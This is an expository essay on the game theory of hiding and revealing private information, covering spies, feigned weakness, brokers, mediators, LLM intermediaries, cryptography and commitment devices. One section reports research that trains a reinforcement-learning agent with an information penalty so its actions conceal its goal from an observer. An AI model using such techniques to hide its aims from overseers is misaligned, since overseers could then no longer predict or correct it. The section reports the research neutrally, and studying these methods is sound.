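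Both kinds of model predicted that play would circle the equilibrium more than approach it. For example, informed players might use their knowledge openly until opponents learn to follow their moves, then gain by misleading them until the opponents stop paying attention. Open use would then be the better choice again. If so, how well a player can hide something depends on what opponents have recently learned to expect.

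### Acting on a secret source

Unlike the opponent in these games, a spy's target can often leave, by changing a code or cutting off contact. During the Second World War, the Allies could read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. If Allied ships had avoided every submarine, the Germans would have realised their messages were being read and changed the cipher. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) works out how often a player in the Allies' position should act on what he knows.

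In Wang's model, a spy always knows what his target is about to do. In each round he can hit, which is worth 1 to him, or miss on purpose. The target thinks he is guessing and judges his skill by his record of hits. Once her estimate of his success rate passes a threshold, she ends the game for good. δ measures the spy's patience, as it does for the waiting exploiters.

Suppose the target starts as if she had already seen one hit and five misses, and leaves when hits make up more than a quarter of the record. If the spy hits immediately, the record becomes two hits in seven and she leaves. If he misses once first, his next hit makes it two in eight, so she stays. A second hit straight after that would make her leave, but he could stay for ever by missing three times before each further hit.

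| Spy's policy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Miss once, then hit twice | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Miss once, hit, then hit every fourth round for ever | 0.53 | 0.92 | 2.62 |

The spy should hit at once if δ is below about 0.62, and keep the target in the game for ever if δ is above about 0.82. In between, the spy should miss once to earn two hits and then let her go. Wang also proves that, when all hits are worth the same, the spy should always take a hit that keeps the target below her threshold. Deceiving a warier target is less worthwhile. If she leaves when hits exceed one in eleven, each further hit takes ten misses, and the spy should keep her in the game for ever only if δ is above about 0.94.

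Wang suggests letting the target change her code at random even when she suspects nothing, as when universities make everyone change passwords. By direct calculation, a 10% chance of this after each round lowers the effective δ from 0.9 to 0.81. The spy would then do better to take two hits and lose her than to stay hidden, so routine changes can make him reveal himself.

Wang admits that the target in this model is mechanical. The target only compares a number with a threshold and never asks why the spy's hits always come after exactly three misses, a pattern that a guesser would be unlikely to produce. Wang therefore regards the model as closer to operations research than to game theory. Against a target who thinks, the spy would at least have to make his misses look random.

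In *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (2023), Lee tested people against targets who could think. One player hides and the other seeks, and some seekers can see where the hider is. After the first stage, the hider decides whether to play a second one. Suppose there are four hiding places and one seeker in five can see. If seekers who can see always go to the right place, being found in the first stage raises the hider's estimate of the chance that the seeker can see from 20% to 50%. A miss would prove that the seeker can't see, so one who can see and misses on purpose would win the hider's complete trust, much as an exploiter wins the holder's trust by leaving the first instalment alone.

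In Lee's experiment, a substantial share of the seekers who could see failed to feign ignorance, although doing so would have earned them more. They had mostly predicted how suspicious the hiders would be, so the mistake doesn't seem to come from misjudging them. The hiders also judged their opponents well and mostly responded in the best way. Acting on a secret too soon was therefore mainly a failure of restraint, and people improved only moderately with practice.

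### Buying reveals what a buyer would pay

Ordinary purchases reveal information in the same way. Suppose a service is worth 10 per period to half of its customers and 4 to the rest. A seller sets a price in each of two periods and can't tell the customers apart. If someone buys at a price above 4 in the first period, the seller learns that the service is worth 10 to the buyer and charges 10 in the second. If he refuses, the seller takes him for a customer who values the service at 4 and charges him 4.

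A customer who values the good at 10 therefore gives up a gain of 6 next period by buying now. If that gain is worth 6δ to him today, he accepts a first price P only if 10 − P is at least 6δ, so he will pay at most 10 − 6δ, or 4.6 if δ is 0.9. Economists call this reluctance to buy the ratchet effect. The name comes from bosses and regulators who raise the target after good results, which leads people to hold back.

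The seller loses by it too. If her δ is also 0.9, she can sell to the better customers at 4.6 and then charge each customer his full value, which earns her 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 8.6 per customer. If she could promise to charge 10 in both periods whatever she learned, she would earn 0.5 × 10 × 1.9 = 9.5. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* reaches the same conclusion about a seller who experiments with prices. Because she can't commit to ignoring what she learns, buyers strategically refuse to buy, and she is worse off.

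The effect is weaker when the private fact may change. Suppose half the customers draw a new value between the periods. A customer who values the good at 10 now will still value it at 10 next time with probability 3/4, so refusing gains him 4.5δ on average instead of 6δ. He will therefore pay up to 5.95 in the first period.

If the holder renegotiates with a partner every year, she will face the ratchet effect. A partner who readily accepts a small share shows that he would have accepted less, and she can use this to offer him less the next year. He therefore has reason to complain about any offer. She would learn more from him under a contract that fixes the shares for several years.

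### Pretending to be weak

A strong player usually wants others to know that it is strong, because they will then concede more, but it may want to hide its strength if they would use the knowledge to prepare. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) starts with an example from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea, and the Americans saw few signs that it would fight. In late November their command estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had in fact moved more than 300,000 troops into Korea, marching at night and hiding by day, and they shattered the American offensive. Schelling had found the secrecy puzzling, because an open deployment might have stopped the advance without a war.

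In Slantchev's model, a challenger demands a share of a prize worth 1. The defender can accept or fight, and before fighting she can pay to mobilise more forces. Only the challenger knows whether he is strong or weak. Suppose that mobilising costs 0.1, that war costs each side another 0.05, and that the challenger's chances of winning are as follows:

| | Defender doesn't mobilise | Defender mobilises |
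|---|---|---|
| Strong challenger | 80% | 60% |
| Weak challenger | 30% | 25% |

Before subtracting its cost, mobilising gains the defender 0.2 against a strong challenger and 0.05 against a weak one, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he is strong is above 1/3. If her prior is 1/2, Slantchev's model has equilibria in which a weak challenger demands about 0.52, and a strong one demands 0.75 half the time and 0.52 the other half. When she sees the smaller demand, her estimate of the chance that he is strong falls to exactly 1/3, and she doesn't mobilise.

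In one of these equilibria, she rejects the larger demand with probability 7/8 and the smaller one with probability 1/4. A strong challenger expects 0.575 from either demand. The smaller demand gives him less if she accepts, but if she rejects it he fights an unprepared opponent. He can't feign weakness every time, because a small demand would then leave her prior of 1/2 that he is strong unchanged, and she would mobilise.

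In general, if p is the prior chance that the challenger is strong and q is the estimate above which the defender mobilises, a strong challenger feigns weakness with probability

f = (1 − p)q / [p(1 − q)].

With q at 1/3, he does so 75% of the time if p is 0.4 and 33% of the time if p is 0.6. If the defender already suspects that he is strong, even a few feints are enough to make her mobilise. Slantchev writes that a more pessimistic defender makes feints more likely, but his own derivative is negative, which means they become less likely.

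A greater advantage from surprise also makes feints rarer. If a strong challenger would win 85% of the time against an unprepared defender, she mobilises once she thinks the probability that he is strong exceeds 1/4, and he can feign weakness only a third of the time. Feints become more common when mobilising reduces her payoff by more. If it reduces her payoff by 0.12, he feigns weakness about 88% of the time.

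In such a situation, a player who sees no costly signal can't safely conclude that the other side is weak. Slantchev explains secret defensive alliances the same way: they deter nobody, but they also give the enemy no reason to arm. He suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis, because open debate makes their resolve hard to hide. In the model, a resolved leader who can't hide that resolve runs a higher risk of war to get the same terms.

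Korea is only one case, and historians disagree about it. Some think the Chinese threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them. Others think China wanted the war, in which case hiding the troops needs no special explanation. The theory also supports luring an opponent into a war less firmly than it supports feigning weakness in a bargain. When Slantchev replaced the fixed chances of winning with a model in which both sides choose how hard to fight, strong challengers still feigned weakness, but only when the defender was certain to accept the smaller demand. He suspects this restriction comes from the particular formula he used for fighting, but no one has yet shown that it does.

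### Training an agent to hide its goal

An AI agent that pursues a goal also reveals it by acting. In 2018, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, showed how to train one to reveal more or less. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. One agent, Alice, knows which of several goals pays. Another, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone to maximise

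expected reward + β × I(A; G | S).

The second term is the mutual information between her action A and the goal G, given her situation S. It measures, in bits, how much an observer can learn about the goal from her action. She is rewarded for making the goal clear if β is positive and penalized for it if β is negative.

To calculate the information, the training program compares what Alice does when pursuing her actual goal with her average behaviour across all goals. Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If she goes left for one and right for the other, her move reveals 1 bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If she goes up for both, it reveals nothing. If she goes left 75% of the time for one goal and 25% for the other, it reveals about 0.19 bits, the same amount as the informed player's opening move in the partial-use game.

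In the first test, Alice and Bob moved around a grid of 25 squares with the possible goals in the two top corners. When Alice trained with a bonus for sharing which goal was the right one, she turned towards it with her first step. When she trained with a penalty for sharing this, she went straight up as far as she could and turned only at the top. The two routes were the same length, but Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it than when she shared it.

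In the second test, both agents needed a key to enter a door, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice could pick up a key that fitted only her door, which showed Bob where to go, or hide her door by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both. Without the penalty, she always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied with her almost every time. With it, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob beat or tied with those versions of her much less than half the time.

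Alice never needs to meet Bob or model him. This helps when practice against a real opponent would be expensive or dangerous, and Strouse and colleagues give financial trading as an example. If her actions carry no information about the goal, no observer, however capable, can guess it better than chance by watching her. But Alice may give up reward to hide something that a less able Bob would not have noticed.

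The penalty is also a rough measure of what an observer learns. Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row, four steps up and two sideways from her goal. If she goes up first, only her last two steps depend on the goal, and the penalty is 2 bits. If every step differs from what she would have done for the other goal, the penalty is 6 bits, even though Bob knows her goal after the first step. The method still favours late turns because they leave fewer revealing steps, but it doesn't directly measure how early Bob finds out, which decides the race.

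Both tests were tiny, and the designers had to choose β themselves. A β that is too weak leaves Alice on the short route, and one that is too strong could make her neglect the goal. Strouse and colleagues describe how to extend the method to continuous movements and larger environments, but they did not test this. They also cite Tsitsiklis and Xu, who derived a trade-off between how long an agent takes to reach its goal and how well an adversary can predict that goal. It is not known when an agent trained with the information penalty achieves the best possible trade-off.

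Other researchers have used the same measures to make behaviour easier to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) gave agents no reward, replaced the goal with a randomly chosen label, and trained them so that an observer could recognise the label from their behaviour. The agents learned a range of distinct skills, which the researchers wanted to reuse on later tasks.

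## Using a third party or a binding commitment

The holder's problem would be easier if someone could look at both sides' private information and tell them only what both would accept. Sometimes an intermediary can do this, or a procedure or computer program that both sides trust.

### Showing interest only when it is mutual

The simplest arrangement of this kind hides only that one side is interested in the other. Speed-dating agencies ask participants to mark the people they would like to see again, and most agencies tell a couple only if both marked each other. The dating app Tinder works similarly. Gall and Reinstein, in *Losing Face*, call such arrangements conditionally anonymous environments. They protect people from loss of face, the harm of having someone know both that you wanted them and that they turned you down.

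Suppose a man values a match at 10 and a rejection that both sides know about at −4, and he thinks the chance of a yes is 0.2. Asking openly is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 to him, so he keeps quiet. Asking through the agency is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, because he doesn't lose face if he is rejected. If the other person reasons the same way, two people who like each other may never find out without the agency.

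Gall and Reinstein suggest that political opponents face the same problem, because a peace offer can look like an admission of weakness. This may be one reason governments often negotiate in secret and announce the talks only if they succeed.

Matching can hide the holder's interest from people who don't want to work with her, but not from exploiters. Someone who says yes and hears nothing can infer that the other person said no, so an exploiter has a strong reason to say yes to everyone and learn exactly who is interested in him. The agency can spot such players by counting how often they say yes, and it can limit how many times each member may do so.

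Discretion also makes it harder to get noticed. On a site with thousands of members, the person a member has chosen may never see that member's profile. This may be why a member who should have many suitable partners gets almost no matches.

### Why a broker can't arrange every good trade

A broker can ask for more than a yes or no. Suppose a seller values an object at 0 or 8 and a buyer values it at 10 or 2, with equal odds, and each knows only their own value. They should trade unless the seller's value is 8 and the buyer's is 2. If they traded in every other case, the average gain would be (10 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3.5.

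The broker asks both for their figures in private. It sets a price of 5 if both are eager (0 and 10), 8 if only the buyer is, and 2 if only the seller is. An eager buyer who answers honestly gains 5 or 2, an average of 3.5. If he claims a value of 2, he loses the deal half the time and otherwise pays 2 and gains 8, an average of 4. So he lies, and an eager seller lies for the same reason.

Changing the prices doesn't help. An eager buyer can always get an average of at least 4 by pretending not to be eager, so the broker has to leave him at least that much, and the same is true of an eager seller. Each is eager half the time, so together they must receive an average of at least 4, but trade creates an average of only 3.5.

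*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a general version of this result for one buyer and one seller whose values are private and independent. If either might value the object more, no procedure can make them trade exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. In the example, the subsidy must average 0.5.

The broker can come close by cancelling some deals. If it cancels one in six of the deals in which only one side is eager, an eager player gets 3.33 whether he is honest or pretends not to be eager, so he has no reason to lie. The average gain falls only from 3.5 to 3.33. But the broker must be able to enforce the cancellations, because if the two players can meet afterwards and trade anyway, an eager player would again gain by pretending.

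A fixed price of 5 needs no broker and reveals very little, but it achieves only 2.5 because the two sides trade only when both are eager. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that fixed prices lose at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The theorem also has exceptions. It assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to people however much they pay and whether or not they get the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is generally possible if people's utility doesn't depend too strongly on their private information. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) consider parties who don't fully know their own values at first. A mediator can always reach an efficient settlement by helping each party discover her value gradually and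 in private while proposing terms, but not by doing everything in one step.

### Mediators who know only what they are told

Most mediators in disputes carry messages and make suggestions, but can't cancel a deal or pay a subsidy. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, asked whether this kind of mediation can prevent a war.

In a version of their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. The first would win a war 40% of the time, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Fighting would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal odds, and only the second knows which. If the first demands 0.5 of the territory, the second accepts at either cost. If the first demands 0.9, the second accepts only if its cost is 0.5. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the first country, so it makes that demand and accepts a 50% risk of war.

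Suppose a mediator now asks the second country for its cost. If he passes the answer on, a country with a high cost gets 0.1 of the territory by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying, so it lies. If he keeps the answer to himself, the country has no reason to lie, but the first country learns nothing. Either way, the risk of war is still 50%.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when agreements are voluntary and each side's cost of war is secret, a mediator whose only information comes from the two sides can achieve only what they could have achieved by cheap talk with each other. This holds whichever side the mediator favours and however many meetings he holds.

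A mediator with his own sources of information can do more. In 1990, when India and Pakistan were close to war, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments American intelligence and war-game results indicating that neither would gain from fighting. Outsiders can also investigate facts such as how much oil lies under a territory, but they can't easily find out how determined a government is. Mediation can also help in games where the players mainly need to coordinate.

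Fey and Ramsay cite a study by Burcu Savun that supports their argument. Savun estimated the chance of successful mediation at 1.4% when the mediator has no independent information and 39.7% when it has a lot. But she measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the countries in conflict. These also give a mediator influence, so information may explain only part of the difference. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 crises and found that passing on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

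A go-between who only repeats what the counterpart told him gives the holder no better evidence than the counterpart's own claims, but a former colleague who saw the counterpart keep a secret gives better evidence. If both sides tell the go-between exactly what they say in public, he is probably adding nothing.

### Improving a deal after signing it

An intermediary can achieve more if the two sides have already settled their main conflict. In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed that parties first negotiate a deal as usual. A neutral expert then interviews each side in confidence and suggests a better deal, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

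Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with a language model as the expert. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain that a teacher had bought by mistake and a small business wanted. Some pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes, and a second agent using the same model read both interviews and wrote a revised deal.

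Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. Participants offered a revision rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those without the intermediary. They also thought the agreement was fairer. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs and fell in the other two. The proposals mostly added terms such as the payment date and who would handle the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs had included any term besides the price in their own deals.

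The experiment does not show how much the new terms were worth. Most required people to give up little, and nobody measured whether people benefited from them later. The pairs without an intermediary had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. The instructions also told participants that both could earn a high bonus, which gave them less reason to fear each other than real negotiators have.

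Still, 87% is far higher than the rate in earlier trials of Raiffa's idea. In one, three of the 14 pairs with inefficient deals that reached the second stage improved their deal. In another, 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals did. The software in those trials relied on preferences that people had stated before they negotiated, and the two sides had to start bargaining again to use its suggestions. The language model asked people about their interests after the deal and wrote the new terms itself.

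### Why secrets are safer once the price is fixed

Suppose a buyer urgently needs the domain for a product launch. If she mentions her deadline before they agree on a price, the seller can hold out for more. Once they have signed, he can't raise the price without her consent, so she can ask for a quick transfer. He may want one too and have hidden this for fear of seeming eager. If they can't agree on a change, the first deal stands.

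Onderstal and Yang (2020), in *Cheap-talk Communication in Procurement*, tested a similar effect of timing without an intermediary. Three suppliers competed in an auction to build a project for a buyer. The project could go in any of three locations, and the suppliers knew which was best for the buyer. In one version, that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers.

Suppose the two cheapest suppliers have costs of 20 and 30 at the best location, and twice that at the next one. Competition pushes the price down to the second-lowest cost, so the winner makes 30 − 20 = 10 at the best location and 60 − 40 = 20 at the worse one. Before the auction, the suppliers would therefore like the buyer to choose the worse location. Once an auction has set the price at 30, the winner still makes 10 if she chooses the best location but loses 10 if she chooses the worse one, so he wants her to choose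 the best.

Winning suppliers recommended the best location 94% of the time after the auction. Before the auction, suppliers recommended it only 42% of the time, and their advice was about as useful as guessing. Buyers earned an average of 218 points per round when they got advice after the auction and 158 when they got it before.

This worked only because the suppliers' remaining interests matched the buyer's. In the other version, the buyer's best location was the most expensive for the suppliers. Winners recommended it 28% of the time after the auction, compared with 36% before it, and the timing did not significantly affect buyers' earnings.

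Signing a deal therefore protects a secret only against uses that the deal rules out. The seller of the domain could still use the buyer's deadline to demand a share of her gains from a quick transfer. A proposal that he can only accept or reject makes this harder. But a clause in the proposal requiring transfer within two days may reveal that she is in a hurry, which matters if they expect to trade again. She should suspect a leak if he opens the next negotiation with something she told only the intermediary.

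The holder gains little from agreeing on a price first. An exploiter would sign any division of the profits, because he plans to make his money outside the contract.

### Whose side the intermediary is on

An intermediary who knows both sides' secrets serves two clients who disagree about some things. Yang and Nyarko call their intermediary an information fiduciary, a legal scholars' term for someone who has a duty not to use private information against the person who gave it.

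The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object to applying this idea to online platforms. They argue that a company can't be loyal both to its users and to shareholders who profit from the users' information, and that the label may mainly help companies avoid stricter regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that the law already deals with fiduciaries who serve several people at once, and that Khan and Pozen confuse the duties of a firm with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko add that their intermediary serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from the information those people give it.

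That answer works for an experiment, but a company selling such a service would have a reason to favour regular customers, such as a landlord who might use it a thousand times while each tenant uses it once. A tenant couldn't detect this from a single proposal, but an auditor could by checking whether proposals tend to favour the regular customer when the two sides' circumstances are similar.

The intermediary may also leak the holder's plan. Suppose it can identify the counterpart's type perfectly, but only if it sees the plan, and that it leaks the plan to an exploiter with probability r. Its help is then worth 3 − 6r to the holder, which is 2.4 if it leaks one time in ten and zero if it leaks half the time.

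Language models have often given secrets away in conversation, as they did in the Chameleon game. Yang and Nyarko's design reduces this risk because the agent that read both interviews only wrote a proposal, and neither side could question it about the other.

### Doing without the third party

Cryptography can sometimes replace the intermediary. For example, two people can check for mutual interest with five playing cards. Each takes one red card and one black card, and a third red card lies face down between them. Each person places their two cards face down on their side of the middle card, with the red card next to it for yes or the black card for no.

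They then cut the row several times, moving cards from one end to the other until nobody knows where it began, and turn all the cards over. If both said yes, the two black cards are next to each other, counting the two ends of the row as neighbours. If either or both said no, the black cards are separated, and the pattern is the same in all three cases. A person who said no therefore learns nothing about the other's answer.

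Secure multi-party computation does the same for more complicated questions. For example, three firms can find the sum of their costs without revealing their individual costs. Each firm splits its figure into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each firm then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums add up to the total. With more elaborate methods, a buyer and a seller can learn whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's without learning anything else.

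These methods keep people's inputs private but don't make them enter the truth. The eager buyer in the broker's example would lie to a secure computation just as he lied to the broker, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies. He could also find the seller's limit by repeating the comparison with invented limits of his own. If the seller's limit is between 0 and 100, seven comparisons are enough to locate it to within 1. A counterpart who keeps breaking off and asking to start again may be doing this. When there are only two players, the one who gets the result first may stop before the other sees it.

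A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend wants to prove that their colours differ without naming them. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he did. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

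If an auditor has digitally signed her accounts, the holder could use such a proof to show that her costs are below a certain limit without revealing the accounts. The proof shows only that the signed costs are below the limit, so the counterpart would not discover an auditor's mistake until the bills arrive.

This works only for statements that a computer can check. No formula can establish that a plan is good or that a stranger is trustworthy. The counterpart has to read the plan to judge it, which reveals it to him. An expert could read it for him if the two sides could find one who had no use for it.

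### Disclosing only to those who commit

The holder would have much less to fear if she could show her plan only to someone who had already bound himself not to misuse it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) worked out what players could achieve if they could all make such commitments.

Their work builds on an idea about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz suggested that each player could submit a program that can read the other program's code. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays anything else, neither player gains by submitting a different one.

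DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Each player submits a device that inspects the other players' devices, decides whom to tell its player's type, and chooses an action. If every device is the agreed one, they all disclose their players' types and carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the other devices share information only among themselves and act in the way that limits that player most.

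*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, works through their example of a war between two countries. The second country may be weak or strong, and it has a weak point that the first could attack if it knew where to look. Inspectors sent to measure the second country's strength would also find the weak point.

Suppose the second country would win a war 30% of the time if it is weak and 70% if it is strong, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the first country thinks its opponent has less than a 2/3 chance of being strong, its best offer is 0.2 of the territory, which a weak opponent accepts and a strong one rejects. A strong opponent then fights and gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it let the inspectors in, it would be offered 0.6 but then attacked at its weak point, so it refuses and there is a war.

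With conditional disclosure, the strong country lets the inspectors in only if the first country's device commits to offer 0.7 and not to attack. The strong country then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the first country gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would have got from war. If the strong country could show its strength without showing its weak point, it wouldn't need the device, because unravelling would lead strong countries to disclose anyway.

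DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each type of player at least what it could secure if the others withheld their information and acted against it. This includes efficient outcomes that no broker could arrange. In the broker's example, the eager buyer could show his value of 10 only to a device already committed to the agreed prices. The two sides would then make every worthwhile trade and gain the full 3.5.

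This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the devices can verify what players disclose. The buyer can refuse to show his value, but he can't falsely claim that it is 2. Players must also be able to make binding commitments that others can read, and they need a shared source of random numbers that nobody can manipulate. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems met these conditions to the degree required.

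### Programs that recognise each other

A device that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would punish a partner willing to cooperate over a harmless difference in code. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution extends a program by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without checking anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. The small chance of unconditional cooperation prevents the two programs from simulating each other forever.

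In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating means disclosing the player's type and carrying out the plan. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with two players it is very similar to Oesterheld's program, except that it punishes the other player with whatever limits him most. The program's flexibility lets others exploit it slightly. By their formula, a player who departs from the agreement can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if ε is 1%, and about 23% if ε is 10%.

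A player still has to prove that the code it shows is the code that will run. If it lies, the others may find out only when it acts, after they have told it their secrets. Showing the code may also reveal the information the device was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. They point out that this needs no mediator, but the agents would still have to trust whoever built the box.

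The devices may also be unable to interpret each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves doubt that separately trained neural networks could do this unless their developers coordinated.

Finally, the players may want different terms. In the war example, the first country would rather offer a strong opponent 0.6 than 0.7, and either offer would avoid the war. The theorem allows both but doesn't determine which the players will use. If one side's device accepts only 0.6 and the other's only 0.7, the devices punish each other and the countries fight. This failure would look like a refusal to cooperate, so if a counterpart's device rejects the holder's, she should check whether he wanted a different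 split before concluding that he is an exploiter.

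## When you cannot list who you may be facing

The holder could calculate what sharing was worth because she had a complete list of possible counterparts and a probability for each. But a real stranger may have abilities or aims she has never thought of. Game theorists call this unawareness, and it is different from thinking something unlikely. A driver who thinks there is a 1% chance of ice on the road can slow down, but one who has never heard of ice on roads can't take precautions against it or learn anything from the absence of a warning sign. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) describes unawareness as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. Bayes' rule can't correct it, because the rule only moves probability between possibilities already on the list.

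### Silence that tells the receiver nothing

Unravelling requires a receiver who wonders why the sender is silent. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) gives an example in which a product has high or low basic quality and may also have an extra feature. The feature makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality one worse, as a powerful motor might do to a machine. The buyer knows build quality varies, but has never thought about motors and assumes every machine has the ordinary kind.

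The seller of a well-built machine with a powerful motor tells the buyer about the motor, and the buyer buys more. The seller of a badly built machine with the same motor doesn't mention it. The buyer works out that the machine is badly built, because he knows the seller of a well-built one could have proved it. But he buys too many, because he buys as many as he would want if the machines had ordinary motors.

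*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) describes a buyer who doesn't know that a product has a rating. A seller does best to hide a rating that would lower the buyer's opinion of the product. If quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the buyer still pays 0.5 to silent sellers, so every seller with quality below 0.5 stays silent. Their products are worth 0.25 on average, half what he pays. A buyer who knew about ratings but thought that a quarter of sellers had none would pay silent sellers only 1/3.

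Both results assume that silence does not change the buyer's beliefs. A buyer who suspects he is missing something, without knowing what, can do better. He could offer everyone a little less, or pay an expert to tell him what to ask about.

Li and Schipper tested the theory in a laboratory. A seller knew a product's quality, which was 2 or 3, and whether it had feature a or feature b. The buyer chose to buy one to four units at $4 each. In one version of the game, buyers didn't know that the features existed. If the product had quality 2 and feature a, a fully informed buyer would buy one unit and earn 14. A buyer who knew only the quality would buy two and earn 8, so the seller should keep quiet about the feature to sell the extra unit.

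Information unravelled significantly less often when buyers were unaware of the features, as the theory predicts, but for a different reason. Sellers naively mentioned a feature when they should have kept quiet, which confused the buyers. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people skilfully exploit others' unawareness.

### Questions and offers that teach

The holder can also do harm by making a counterpart aware of an option he had not considered. Suppose the good report has raised her estimate that he is a partner to 0.46, but a quarter of partners would turn into exploiters if it occurred to them to sell the plan to a rival shipping firm. She asks him whether he would ever do that. Everyone says no, so she learns nothing from the answer, but the question has given some of them the idea. The chance that she is facing a partner falls to about 0.35, which is below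 her threshold of 0.375. Sharing was worth about 1.4 to her before the question, and now she would expect to lose about 0.5 by it.

A menu of offers can do the same, because each option shows what kind of person might choose it. A counterpart who must post a bond that he forfeits if he resells the plan learns that someone would pay for it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) describes earlier contract models in which one side has this reason to say less. In one, an employer who mentions a better way of working must then pay the worker enough to choose it. In another, an insurer names some risks in its policy and leaves out others.

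The holder can avoid some of this with a general clause, under which the counterpart forfeits the bond if he uses the plan for anything outside the project. The clause covers misuses she hasn't thought of and doesn't suggest any to him, but a judge will find it harder to apply than a list of specific misuses.

### Who will tell a buyer what she has missed

Francetich and Schipper work out when people who know what is missing from a player's list will say so. In their model, a buyer wants units of a good from a contractor and doesn't know his cost per unit. She plans to offer a menu of quantities and payments, as the software firm did, but she hasn't thought of some of the possible costs. Before she writes the menu, the contractor can tell her that other costs exist without revealing his own. For example, he might tell her that some contractors must pay for a permit she has never heard of.

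Suppose a contractor's cost per unit is equally likely to be 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99, and q units are worth 50q − 0.25q² to the buyer. If she hasn't thought of 2.99, her best menu is 98 units for 192 or 94 units for 188. A contractor with a cost of 2.99 would lose money on either. If she learns about that cost, she adds an offer of 90 units for 270. She must then raise the payments for 98 and 94 units to 282 and 278, or contractors with lower costs would choose the new offer.

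| Contractor's cost per unit | Profit if she hasn't thought of 2.99 | Profit if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94.98 | 184.98 |
| 1.99 | 0.94 | 90.94 |
| 2.99 | 0 | 0.90 |

Every contractor gains from telling her, whatever his cost. She gains as well, because she can now trade with all three.

The opposite happens when she hasn't thought of the lowest cost. She offers 96 units for 284 or 92 units for 276, and a contractor with a cost of 0.99 takes the larger order and earns 188.96. If he told her that such low costs exist, she would realise that only a low-cost contractor could want her to know. She would then offer him 98 units for 98, and he would earn 0.98. Nobody tells her, so she keeps overpaying without any sign that something is wrong.

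Contractors may sometimes keep quiet about high costs too. Francetich and Schipper give an example with five possible costs, from 0.99 to 4.99, in which the buyer hasn't thought of the highest. A contractor with a cost of 0.99 earns 278.98 if he says nothing. If he mentions the highest cost, she may conclude that only a high-cost contractor would do so and write a menu for costs of 3.99 and 4.99 alone, in which case he would earn 277.92. This exception may rarely matter, because the loss is tiny and requires her to be 98% sure that his cost is 3.99.

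When the buyer learns of a new type, she keeps the relative odds of the old ones, a rule that theorists call reverse Bayesianism. If she had given two types probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and she gives the new one 0.1, the first two become 0.27 and 0.63. But if she learned of the new type from the counterpart himself, she can rule out any type that would not have wanted her to find out.

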